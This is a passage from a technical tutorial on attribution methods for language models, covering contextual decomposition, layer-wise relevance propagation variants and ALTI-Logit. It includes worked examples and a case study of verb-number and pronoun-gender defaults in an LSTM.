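The tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and colleagues therefore add the terms one at a time and record how much each raises the result. Since this depends on the order, they average over all orders. The result is the Shapley value from the previous section, applied inside a single gate. There are at most four terms (the current word, the earlier $\beta$, the earlier $\gamma$ and the intercept), so there are never more than 24 orders. For two terms the share of the first is

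$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose a word contributes $y = 1$ and the intercept is $b = 0.5$. The total to divide between them is $\tanh(1.5) = 0.905$. The word adds 0.762 if it comes first and 0.443 if it comes second, for an average of 0.602. The intercept adds 0.462 if it comes first and 0.144 if it comes second, for an average of 0.303.

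Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they used only the orders in which the intercept comes first. In the example, the intercept then gets 0.462 and the word 0.443. The word's share of the total falls from two thirds to just under half, although the model and the input are the same. Both divisions add up to 0.905, so one cannot tell from the sum which is right.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that an intercept placed first gets the same credit however large the other terms are. If $y$ rises from 1 to 3, the intercept still gets 0.462 under this rule. Averaged over both orders, its credit falls to 0.233, because the word alone now brings tanh close to 1, leaving the intercept little to add. Jumelet and colleagues therefore use all the orders.

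The sigmoid also leaves a constant to assign, because $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 rather than 0. For the same two terms, $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.818, but the differences add up to only 0.318. The remaining 0.5 is present before any term is added, so it is natural to assign it to the intercept. The intercept then accounts for more than 60% of the gate's value, even before it receives its share of the differences.

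### Dividing up the products

Once the activation functions are split, $i_t \odot g_t$ is a product of two sums, which expands into cross-terms. Murdoch and colleagues put a cross-term in $\beta$ if both factors come from the phrase, or if one does and the other is an intercept. They put every cross-term that involves an outside word in $\gamma$, along with the product of the two intercepts. The same rule divides $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$. They don't split the output gate, because doing so did not improve their results, so it multiplies both $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

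The rule for outside words explains the method's best-known example, a restaurant review containing "used to be my favorite". For the phrase "my favorite", "used to be" is outside the phrase and changes the gates that act on it, but the resulting cross-terms go to $\gamma$. Contextual decomposition scores "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Gradient times input, leave-one-out and integrated gradients all miss that "favorite" is positive.

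Murdoch and colleagues also compared each method's word scores with the weights in a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up one weight per word. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and 0.51 for leave-one-out. On Yelp reviews, an older LSTM method did slightly better than contextual decomposition, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.52. Another test used film reviews that human labels showed to contain a long phrase at odds with the overall verdict. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, while contextual decomposition clearly separated the positive phrases from the negative ones.

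These tests measure plausibility, and the other methods may correctly answer a different question. For example, "favorite" does help to make "used to be my favorite" negative, since "used to be my least favorite" is close to praise. Contextual decomposition estimates what a phrase contributes without the help of other words, which is useful for checking a suspected shortcut. If "7/10" has a high score of its own, the rating pushes towards "positive" without relying on the praise around it. The method also scores the rating as one phrase, so users don't have to decide how to combine scores for its tokens.

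Phrase scores don't add up to the score of a longer phrase, and the gap measures interaction. For "not bad", Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of "not" and "bad" from the score of the pair. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turn the gap into a general measure for two sets of words $A$ and $B$:

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

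Here $h_A$ is the $\beta$ part of the state when $A$ is the chosen phrase. The measure is 0 if the two sets contribute independently. In an LSTM language model, it was generally higher for words close together in the sentence's grammar, even among pairs the same number of words apart. A developer could use it to check whether a rating's effect in a film classifier depends on the praise around it.

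But changing words outside the phrase can still change the inside part, $\beta$, because the whole output gate multiplies it and the averaging over orders uses the outside terms too. Saphra and Lopez found that the two parts added up to the model's logits with a relative error below 0.00001. They warn that this figure does not measure another error, in how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions.

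Computation is a smaller limitation. The method needs no training or gradients, only a modified forward pass for each phrase. But a 20-word sentence contains 210 contiguous phrases, so scoring all of them takes 210 passes.

### Choosing the interactions

The two products in the memory update give 15 cross-terms, and the original rule puts five of them in the phrase's part. In generalised contextual decomposition, Jumelet and colleagues let the analyst choose which of the 15 to include. They also split the output gate.

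Their main set adds two kinds of cross-term to the original five. The first multiplies material from the phrase by a gate value from other words. They reason that later words may control when information comes out without supplying it. For example, a plural subject determines the form of a verb, but the words in between help determine when the verb comes. The reverse case, in which the phrase supplies the gate value and other words supply the material, counts as outside. The second addition is the product of two intercepts, which counts as inside only while the current word belongs to the phrase.

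A second set leaves out every interaction with an intercept. The table applies the three rules to invented numbers for a word inside the phrase. The input gate is 0.9, the sum of 0.3 from the phrase, 0.1 from other words and 0.5 from the intercept. The new material is 0.3, the sum of 0.4 from the phrase, −0.2 from other words and 0.1 from the intercept.

| Gate × material | Value | Original rule | Generalised, main set | Generalised, no intercepts |
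|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase × phrase | 0.12 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Phrase × intercept | 0.03 | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Intercept × phrase | 0.20 | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Other words × phrase | 0.04 | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Phrase × other words | −0.06 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Other words × other words | −0.02 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Other words × intercept | 0.01 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
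| Intercept × other words | −0.10 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Intercept × intercept | 0.05 | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| **The phrase's part of 0.27** | | **0.35** | **0.44** | **0.16** |

The phrase's part ranges from 0.16 to 0.44, and the first two values exceed the whole product because the outside part is negative. The three values measure different things and none is the true contribution, so a phrase score means little unless the developer also reports the set of interactions.

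The third set in the paper isolates the intercepts. It puts them inside, along with the network's initial state, and moves all the words outside. The words still affect the gates, but they contribute nothing else to the result. This result is roughly the model's default answer, and a later section uses it to find defaults for verb number and pronoun gender.

The order in which the intercept enters a curve also affects these results. In one test, Jumelet and colleagues removed all intercept interactions and checked whether the subject's score alone still favoured the correct singular verb. In the simplest sentences, it did so 69.7% of the time when they averaged over all orders, but only 7.7% of the time when the intercept came first. They noticed how much the order mattered only after reviewers had read the paper, but the new numbers did not change their overall conclusions.

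### Passing relevance back through a transformer

Contextual decomposition works forwards from the first word, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, works backwards from the logit. LRP treats the logit as an amount of "relevance", divides it among the numbers in the layer below, and repeats this down to the embeddings. A word's score is the total relevance of the entries in its embedding.

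Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out the rules side by side. For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 and the intercept contributes 1, so that $z_j = 5$. If a relevance of 10 arrives from the layer above, the inputs receive 12 and −4, and the intercept absorbs the remaining 2. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance to its input unchanged.

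Because intercepts absorb relevance, the words' scores generally don't add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues suggest checking the software by setting all the model's intercepts to zero and seeing whether the scores then add up. Sharing the absorbed relevance equally among the inputs also restores the total, but it credits the words with the intercepts' contribution, which they did not cause.

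Two parts of the transformer don't fit the linear rule. One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its standard deviation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show what ordinary gradient times input does there:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

The $\epsilon$ in this formula is a small constant in the layer itself. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through. This is because gradient times input, summed over a layer, measures the effect of scaling all the inputs together, and normalisation cancels almost all of that effect.

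The other part is attention, where the output at position $j$ is a weighted average $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. The words affect this average through both the vectors $x_i$ and the weights $p_{ij}$, and gradient times input counts both effects. The total can therefore be too large or too small, which makes the explanation overstate or understate the contribution of some attention heads.

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the standard deviation and the attention weights as constants while they compute the explanation. Both operations are then linear, and the ordinary rule applies. Later papers call this version CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". Its drawback is that a word gets no credit for directing attention. For example, if the word "score" in a review causes the model to attend to "7/10" in the same sentence, CP-LRP assigns the relevance at this step to "7/10" and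 none to "score", even if the model would not have attended to "7/10" without "score".

### AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, pass relevance through the attention weights too. When two numbers multiply, each gets half of the relevance. Take an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 8, with a product of 4 that goes straight into the logit:

| Method | Attention weight | Value | Total |
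|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| AttnLRP | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The weight's half then has to pass through the softmax that produced it. Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax with a straight-line approximation at the current input, which gives

$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a raw attention score and $s_i$ the resulting weight. For raw scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119. If the first weight receives a relevance of 4, the first raw score gets $2 \times (4 - 0.881 \times 4)$, or about 0.95, and the second gets 0. The remaining 3.05 is not assigned to any word. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that softmax has something like an intercept, because it produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. They keep the rule by Ali and colleagues for layer normalisation.

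One test of these methods removes words in order of relevance. If the ranking is faithful, removing the most relevant words first should quickly reduce the model's support for its answer, while removing the least relevant first should have little effect. Plotting that support as words are removed gives a curve for each order, and the score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better. With LLaMA 2-7b, a 2023 language model, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on IMDB reviews, against 1.72 for CP-LRP, 1.23 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for gradient times input. For predicting the next word on Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85.

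Neither version gives credit to word order. A transformer needs an explicit signal for each position, and older models such as BERT add a position vector to each word's embedding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that existing rules ignore the position vector's share, which breaks conservation. They give each position its own relevance. For a position vector $P_i$ and an embedding $E_i$, the position's part is

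$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}$$

where $R(z_i)$ is the relevance of their sum. Newer models rotate vectors inside each attention layer to mark position, and for these Bakish and colleagues collect a separate share at every layer. This could help with a film classifier that relies mainly on the last sentence, since the fault lies in where the words stand. However, their final score for each token adds up only the positive contributions, so it hides evidence against the prediction and no longer adds up to the logit.

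Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, take a different route with ALTI-Logit. It starts from the final vector at the last position, which is the sum of the embedding $x^0$, the attention outputs $\tilde{x}^l$ and the feed-forward outputs $o^l$. The logit of a word $w$ is this vector multiplied by the word's output weights $U_w$, so it is a sum too:

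$$\text{logit}_w = x^0 U_w + \sum_l \tilde{x}^l U_w + \sum_l o^l U_w$$

If we hold the attention weights and the normalisation constant, each attention output is a sum over the earlier positions, so we can calculate how many logits each position contributed at each layer. In later layers, each position's vector mixes information from several input words. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also estimate what fraction of each vector came from each input word, by multiplying the mixing proportions of all the layers below.

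They illustrate this with a model that predicts "time". In one layer, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to this prediction. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so the score for "upon" from this layer is $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$. The method also has a contrastive version.

ALTI-Logit does not trace the feed-forward outputs back to words. If a feed-forward layer at the last position turns "7/10" into support for "positive", the method attributes that support to the layer and not to the rating. The developer can see how much the heatmap leaves out, because the feed-forward layers have their own shares of the logit. If these shares make up most of the logit, the heatmap explains only a small part of the prediction.

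| Method | Runs on | Attention weights | What no word gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | LSTMs | None in the model | Interactions with words outside the phrase |
| CP-LRP | Transformers | Constant | The intercepts' share |
| AttnLRP | Transformers | Receive relevance | The shares of the intercepts and the softmax |
| ALTI-Logit | Next-token predictors | Constant | The shares of the feed-forward layers and the intercepts |

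No method is best overall in the table or in a subject-verb benchmark by Arras and colleagues, where the best method depends on the model family.

### One backward pass

LRP once required special software that replaced the backward calculation of every layer. Ali and colleagues noticed that they could compute it as ordinary gradient times input on a slightly altered model. Programming libraries for neural networks have a "detach" function that keeps a number's value but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Detaching the attention weights and the standard deviations gives the CP-LRP rules for those layers.

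Arras and colleagues extended the trick to AttnLRP and proved that it reproduces the explicit rules. They write each product as

$$\hat{z} = 0.5\,z_a z_b + \big[0.5\,z_a z_b\big]_{\text{detach}}$$

The two halves sum to the original value, so the prediction does not change. But the gradient passes only through the first half, so each factor gets half the relevance. For an activation function $g$, the output is written as $z \cdot [g(z)/z]_{\text{detach}}$. Linear layers need no change, and neither does the softmax, because its AttnLRP rule is already gradient times input.

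The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text. The new version of AttnLRP avoids the division in the linear rule, so it needs no $\epsilon$. It ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as the older software on BERT, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. This speed makes it practical to explain thousands of predictions and look for patterns. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the one-pass form on forecasting models and averages the absolute scores over many examples to rank the inputs.

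The developer still has to find and change the right lines of code for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids this by working on the graph of basic operations that the software records when a model runs. It passes relevance backwards through that graph, processing each operation only after all the relevance from later operations has reached it.

### The same function with different scores

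One of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's requirements for attributions is that they be the same for any two networks that always give the same output for the same input. They called this implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of three numbers to show that AttnLRP violates it.

Let $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. A program can compute this as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ or as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$. In the first case, AttnLRP assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which it then splits into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. In the second case, it assigns 12 to $x_1$ and 6 each to $x_2$ and $x_3$.

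| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP on $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. These scores don't depend on the bracketing, but they add up to 72, so they aren't a decomposition of 24. Achtibat and colleagues also have a rule for a product of any number of factors, which would give 8 to each input if the program multiplied all three in one step. The scores depend on the bracketing when the rule is applied to two factors at a time.

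You et al. then trained a small attention network on images of handwritten digits. They left out the softmax, so the network's two matrix multiplications could run in either order and give the same result. AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for both. The example shows that some of the differences between scores can come from how a programmer arranged the calculation. It doesn't show that AttnLRP gives a wrong heatmap for BERT, because standard transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering.

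Their second objection is that the softmax rule uses a straight-line approximation, which describes small changes, while removing a word can change the attention weights a lot. To measure how much this matters, You and colleagues compared both kinds of LRP with leave-one-out on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews. For each dataset, the first column shows the correlation with leave-one-out, and the second shows the gap between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first. Higher is better for both.

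| Method | Short reviews (SST): correlation | Short reviews: removal test | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short reviews, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute this to the softmax rule, but CP-LRP also doesn't split relevance equally between attention weights and values as AttnLRP does, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. The difference almost disappears on IMDB, and they suggest this is because words in longer texts depend on one another more.

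Removal tests, which insert or delete many words in order of relevance, provide some evidence for AttnLRP. On these tests, the LLaMA results by Achtibat and colleagues clearly favour AttnLRP, but they came out a year before the objection, so they were not a direct response to it. The BERT results are less clear, since AttnLRP is slightly ahead on the short reviews and CP-LRP on IMDB.

Leave-one-out does much worse than either kind of LRP in the IMDB removal test, so it is a doubtful standard for judging other methods. In the previous section's example, it gave 0 to both "3/10" and "dreadful" because either cue alone was enough to produce the full score. LRP passes the full relevance of 1 through the ceiling on that score and divides it in proportion, so each cue gets 0.5. A method that agreed perfectly with leave-one-out would miss the rating's contribution. The removal tests are also flawed,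 because a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP take little enough compute to run both on the same prediction, and they differ mainly in how they credit words for directing attention. If a word such as "score" ranks high under AttnLRP and low under CP-LRP, it may be directing the model's attention to the rating. The developer can test this by replacing the word and checking whether the attention to the rating and the logit both change. When You et al. switched between the two rules one layer at a time, agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers, so disagreements that arise there deserve the most suspicion.

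## A worked case: verb number and pronoun gender

Jumelet and colleagues used generalised contextual decomposition to find out how a language model gets grammar right. After "The boys near the car", a good model gives "greet" a higher score than "greets". We know that "boys" should determine the verb form, because an English verb agrees with its subject and not with other nouns nearby. That makes an explanation of the model's choice easier to judge than a heatmap of a film review.

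The model was a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. A second LSTM, from Józefowicz and colleagues, gave similar results. The test sentences came from templates by Lakretz and colleagues. The simplest have the form "The boy greets". In the noun and name sets, a distractor stands between the subject and the verb but is grammatically irrelevant to the verb. The distractor is a second noun in the noun set, as in "The boys near the car greet", and a person's name in the name set, as in "The boys near Pat greet".

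### Two tests of where an answer comes from

The first test measures how much each earlier word contributes to the verb's logit $z$. The decomposition gives the part $\beta^z$ that comes from the word, and dividing by the whole gives its share:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\beta^z}{z}$$

When the subject was plural and the distractor singular, the subject contributed the largest share of the plural verb's logit. When the subject was singular and the distractor plural, the subject contributed a surprisingly small share of the singular verb's logit, and much of the logit came from words that have no grammatical number.

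The second test keeps one source of information and discards the rest. Jumelet and colleagues took only the subject's part of each logit and checked whether the correct verb form still scored higher than the wrong one. If the model relies on the subject, accuracy should go up, because the distractor can no longer interfere. They did the same for the intercepts inside the LSTM, using the interaction set that moves all the words outside. The results for the noun set were:

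| Subject | Distractor | Full model | Subject alone | Intercepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

When the subject is plural and the distractor is singular, the intercepts alone never give the right verb, so the full model's correct answers in this row must come from the words. The subject's contribution alone gives the right verb every time.

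When both nouns are singular, the intercepts alone get 99.8% right, but only because they favour the singular verb in nearly every sentence, whatever the subject. The subject alone gets 93.0% right, less than the full model. So in at least 6.2% of these sentences, the full model's correct answer didn't rest on the subject, whose own part favoured the wrong verb. In most of the others, the subject and the intercepts would each have been enough, like "3/10" and "dreadful" in the earlier example, and we can't tell from the table which one determined the answer. Jumelet and colleagues say the model uses default reasoning, meaning it predicts a singular verb unless it finds evidence for a plural one.

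The output layer also adds an intercept to each word's logit, and these intercepts are higher on average for plural verbs. The figures for the subject alone include them. Without them, the subject alone gives the correct verb 99.7% of the time when both nouns are singular. A singular noun therefore favours the singular verb, but sometimes too weakly to outweigh the output layer's higher intercepts for plural verbs. The intercepts inside the LSTM make up the shortfall.

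### Supplying the score and changing the answer

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied the same LSTM on the same templates and found that singular subjects matter in every sentence. They used integrated gradients with an unusual baseline, the point halfway between the embeddings of the noun's singular and plural forms, so the score measures the effect of the noun being "boy" rather than "boys". The score favoured the correct verb in 100% of sentences, for both singular and plural subjects.

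They also split this effect among the routes that a signal can take through the LSTM's gates. The route that carried the most runs from the subject into the second layer's cell state, where the grammatical number stays until the model predicts the verb. In the simplest sentences, this route carried 47% of the positive attribution for singular subjects and 33% for plural ones. In sentences with a distractor noun, which had nearly 7,000 routes, it still carried 10% and 5%, respectively.

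The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. The decomposition shows how much of the score comes from the noun, and a singular noun contributes little because the intercepts already favour the singular. Lu and colleagues show what would change if the noun's number changed. The accuracies in the table support Lu and colleagues' finding. The first and third rows differ only in the subject's number, and the full model gets 99.2% and 92.0% right, so its choice of verb nearly always changes with the subject. The low share for "boy" therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores singular subjects.

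### "He" and "she"

In the second half of their study, Jumelet and colleagues give the model sentence openings such as "The father likes the woman, because", which can continue with "he" or "she". Since both are grammatical, they count how often the model scores "he" higher than "she" instead of measuring accuracy, using 500 sentences for each combination of subject and object. One collection uses nouns whose gender is clear, such as "king" and "bride". The other uses job titles from WinoBias, a test set by Zhao and colleagues, which are neutral in meaning but stereotypically male ("doctor") or female ("nurse").

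The table shows the percentage of sentences in which "he" scored higher.

| Subject, object | Clear gender: full model | Subject alone | Object alone | Job titles: full model | Subject alone | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Male, female | 58.6 | 100 | 47.2 | 94.6 | 100 | 95.4 |
| Female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 | 100 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 100 |
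| Female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 92.8 | 97.4 |

The intercepts alone favoured "he" in 100% of the sentences in every row, for both collections. With two clearly female nouns, the full model almost always preferred "she". When Jumelet and colleagues kept only one of those two nouns, "he" usually still scored higher. Much of this is due to the output layer's intercept, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". That difference by itself makes "he" about five times as likely. Without the output layer's intercept, either noun alone favoured "she" in about 99% of the sentences.

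So the model does connect pronouns to nouns of the right gender, but it needs more evidence for "she" than for "he". Stereotypically female job titles rarely provide enough. Even with two such titles, the full model preferred "he" 84.6% of the time.

Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats stereotypically male jobs as male but not stereotypically female jobs as female. The default could produce much of this pattern without any stereotype, since the model would also use "he" after a job title that carried no gender for it. The titles themselves do have an effect, the difference between 100% for two male titles and 84.6% for two female ones, but it is smaller than the effect of the default.

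Jumelet and colleagues infer that frequency in the training text does not by itself determine the default. The default pronoun, "he", occurred nearly four times as often as "she", but the default verb number is singular even though the plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often as the singular forms.

For verbs, the raw count may be misleading. As Lu and colleagues note, the English plural form is also the infinitive, so a count of "greet" includes "to greet" and "will greet". After a noun phrase like "The boy near the car", where the model has to choose between singular and plural, singular verbs may well be more common. The output layer's intercepts follow the raw counts in both cases.

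### Is a default a bug?

For verb number, defaulting to singular could be a sound strategy. A subject that is not plural is singular, so the rule "singular unless the subject is plural" always gives the same answer as "match the subject". If the model always recognised plural subjects, its answers would stay correct however the data shifted, and the rule would not be a shortcut. The rule may also be efficient, because the network has to carry only one signal to the verb instead of two.

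The same argument fails for pronouns. "He unless there is evidence of a woman" is not equivalent to "match the person's gender", because many nouns, such as "nurse" and "doctor", don't indicate gender. The model treats the lack of evidence for a woman as evidence of a man, so a user who had it complete sentences about nurses would mostly get sentences about men. This is unfair even though "he" is the more common pronoun in the training text. The preference for "he" would also be hard to find in a heatmap of the words, which leaves out the intercepts. Changing only the embeddings of job titles would not remove the preference from the intercepts.

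The singular default is a sound strategy, but the model can still carry it out badly. If the default causes errors, they should fall on plural subjects, where the model has to override it. The name set fits this pattern, with accuracy of 99.3% for singular subjects and 68.9% for plural ones. But in the noun set, the full model did worse on singular subjects with a plural distractor (87.2%) than on plural subjects with a singular distractor (92.0%).

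One explanation that fits the noun set is that any plural noun can trigger the override, even if it is the distractor, like "cars" in "The boy near the cars". Lu and colleagues found direct support for this when they replaced the values along the distractor's main route with averages over all sentences. Accuracy on singular subjects with a plural distractor rose from 74% to 94%. Accuracy on plural subjects with a singular distractor also rose, from 80% to 92%, so singular distractors cause errors too.

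The same experiment exposed a clearer case than the default of correct answers given for the wrong reason. When both nouns were plural, cutting the distractor's route lowered accuracy from 97% to 91%. In those sentences, the model had been helped by a noun that should not have influenced its answer. An accuracy score can't separate this help from grammatical ability, and only a comparison with mismatched distractors reveals it.

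Lu and colleagues also cut the main routes from both nouns at once, leaving the model with little information about number. The model then chose the singular verb in 61% to 66% of the sentences. This suggests a singular default, as Jumelet and colleagues found, but a much weaker one than the near-total preference they found for the intercepts alone. Lu and colleagues, however, guessed that the default was plural, because the greater frequency of plural forms might explain why the main route carries less of the attribution for plural subjects.

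### How far the numbers depend on the method

The size of the default also depends on whether the decomposition follows the all-orders or the intercept-first convention from the previous section. The table compares the two conventions for the subject alone, with every intercept interaction removed.

| Sentences | All orders: singular subject | All orders: plural subject | Intercept first: singular subject | Intercept first: plural subject |
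|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 69.7% | 100% | 7.7% | 65.7% |
| Noun set, same number | 72.7% | 99.8% | 14.8% | 81.0% |
| Noun set, different number | 60.5% | 100% | 14.3% | 82.7% |

Accuracy for singular subjects falls sharply when the intercept comes first, but Jumelet and colleagues kept their conclusion because singular subjects depend more on the intercepts than plural subjects do under both conventions. The comparison supports that conclusion but not any particular size for the difference, which on simple sentences is 30 percentage points under one convention and 58 under the other. Leaving out the output layer's intercept as well shrinks the 30-point gap to about 14 points.

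The convention can even create or remove a finding. On simple sentences with a singular subject, the full model is always right. With the ordinary interaction set and all orders, the subject alone gives the right answer only 73.3% of the time, which suggests that more than a quarter of the correct answers depend on something else. With the intercept first, the subject alone is right 100% of the time, so that evidence disappears. The corresponding gap for two singular nouns is less sensitive to the convention, changing only from 6.2 to 8.0 points.

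### Patterns no grammar book would predict

In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) studied the same LSTM and found high scores for several words that seem like they should not affect the verb. Hao applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, using ten kinds of sentence. The subject had the highest absolute score in 65% of the simplest sentences but only 32% of those with a distractor after a preposition.

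"The" often scored about as high as the nouns, although its form is the same with singular and plural nouns. In 22% of cases, a positive score for "the" outweighed a negative score for its noun. Jumelet and colleagues similarly found that words without number support the prediction of singular verbs.

Capitalisation also affects accuracy. When Hao capitalised the first word of each test sentence, which earlier tests had left in lower case, accuracy rose from 65% to 84% on sentences with a distractor after a preposition. Hao suggests that "The" marks the first noun as a likely subject, because "The" appears almost only at the start of a sentence. This shortcut works on edited text such as Wikipedia but fails on text without capitals.

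Some patterns that look wrong are partly sensible. In "The farmers smile and swim", the model draws heavily on "smile" when it predicts "swim". Two verbs joined by "and" normally share a subject, so copying the first verb's number is sound. But in longer sentences of this type, "and" also pushes the model towards a plural verb, probably because phrases like "the boy and the girl" take one. This is a mistake in "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", where the subject is singular.

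The word "like" caused errors for another reason. It can be a verb, a preposition, a noun or an adjective, so the model predicts it in more places than "likes". When Hao left out the test sentences that contained either form, accuracy on the longer "and" sentences rose from 81% to 95%. A developer who saw only the average might have blamed sentence length for the errors.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "The officers that the parents hate laugh". The words "hate" and "parents" had the highest scores. The model's accuracy was only 69%, or 57% when "that" was left out. Hao concludes that the model relies on the wrong noun here, so it is right mainly when the two nouns happen to have the same number.

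Hao still argues that the model's overall success at agreement does not come from spurious correlations. Across the ten kinds of sentence, accuracy correlated at 0.65 with how often the subject had the top score. But ten points are few, and the sentences with "and" show that a model can succeed by a sound method that doesn't rely on the subject. The correlation is better evidence that finding the subject helps than that the model always finds it.

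### Does the default reappear in newer models?

Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, extended contextual decomposition to an LSTM with an added attention layer. They trained English and Dutch versions and checked whether the subject contributed more to the correct verb form than to the wrong one. For the English model, the results with mismatched distractors were:

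| Subject | Distractor | Correct verb | Subject favours the correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Plural | 83.8% | 93.5% |
| Plural | Singular | 82.5% | 8.8% |

By the second measure, plural subjects nearly always support the singular verb. The model's behaviour shows no such overwhelming singular bias, since the accuracies are almost equal. Kersten and colleagues leave the cause of this mismatch open. One possible cause is the decomposition itself, because its rule for attention credits the subject only with what it would produce without the other words. Plural evidence that depends on those words would then not count as the subject's contribution.

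They also trained an ordinary LSTM of almost the same design as Gulordava's. On English sentences with mismatched nouns, it got 54.8% right for singular subjects and 93.3% for plural ones. Its errors lean strongly towards the plural, so the singular default may be specific to one trained network rather than a property of LSTMs in general.

For transformers, the most direct evidence comes from Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns for people. In the embedding layers of three language models, nearly all the features that affected verb number marked the plural, and only one, in Llama-3.1-8b, marked the singular.

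They then changed the strongest plural feature on the subject. They removed it from plural nouns or added it to singular ones, and measured how much of the difference in verb preference between the singular and plural sentences this made up. For sentences with a distractor after a preposition, the results were:

| Model | Removing the plural feature | Adding the plural feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 63% | 26% |
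| Gemma-2-2b | 47% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 33% | 67% |

The three models seem to store number in similar ways, but changing it affects them differently. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark works better than adding it, as one would expect if the models default to the singular. In Llama, the largest of the three, adding it works better.

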